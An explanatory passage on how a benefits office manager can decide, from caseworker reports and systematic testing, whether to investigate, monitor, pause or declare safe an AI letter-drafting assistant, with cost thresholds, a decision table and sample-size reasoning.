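Suppose confusing 1s and 7s would cost claimants and the office $20,000 before anyone noticed. An afternoon of the engineer's time costs $400, so investigating is worthwhile if the probability of this error exceeds 2%. Going back to writing letters by hand for two weeks costs $5,000, so pausing is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 25%.

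With three independent reports, the probability was 57%, which would justify a pause while the engineer investigates. With the shared news story, it was 18%, enough for an investigation but not a pause. When fewer than three caseworkers reported the fault, it was 4.5%, which is still high enough that the engineer should run the test. The dollar figures involve value judgements, especially about how much a family suffers when its rent money doesn't arrive. If the fault could lead to an irreversible eviction, the loss is larger and the manager should act on weaker evidence.

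| Decision | Practitioner evidence that can support it | Systematic evidence the office still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | One specific account, or a good reason to expect a fault | None beforehand |
| Monitor | Several vague accounts, or signs that a problem is growing | A count of failures and of the drafts that staff checked |
| Pause | One documented case of serious harm, or several independent accounts | A test before the office starts using the tool again |
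| Declare safe | None is enough alone | Tests or audits of the current version, large enough to show that serious failures are acceptably rare |

Monitoring suits problems that practitioners notice but can't describe precisely. If caseworkers say that their colleagues have become careless, the manager can't test a claim that vague. But the caseworkers can suggest something for the case-file system to count, such as how many originals their colleagues open each week.

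A pause is easier to justify than a permanent ban because the manager can reverse it. The pause should have an end date and a test for when the office can resume using the assistant. Otherwise, the office might keep the assistant switched off for months because of the most recent alarming story, while the backlog that led the office to buy it delays other families' payments.

Sometimes the manager should refuse to give a number. Mengesha and colleagues rank sources for estimating harm, with direct measurement first, then combinations of indirect data, then expert elicitation. They recommend making no estimate if the experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Caseworkers' estimates of how often the assistant gives a wrong appeal deadline might run from one letter in 20 to one in 5,000. The average would look precise without meaning much, so it would be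 better to record the rate as unknown and check a sample of letters.

Declaring the assistant safe requires the most evidence, and practitioners' reassurance should count least toward that decision. By the rule of three, the office would need to carefully check about 3,000 letters from the current version and find no wrong amounts to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one letter in 1,000 contains one.
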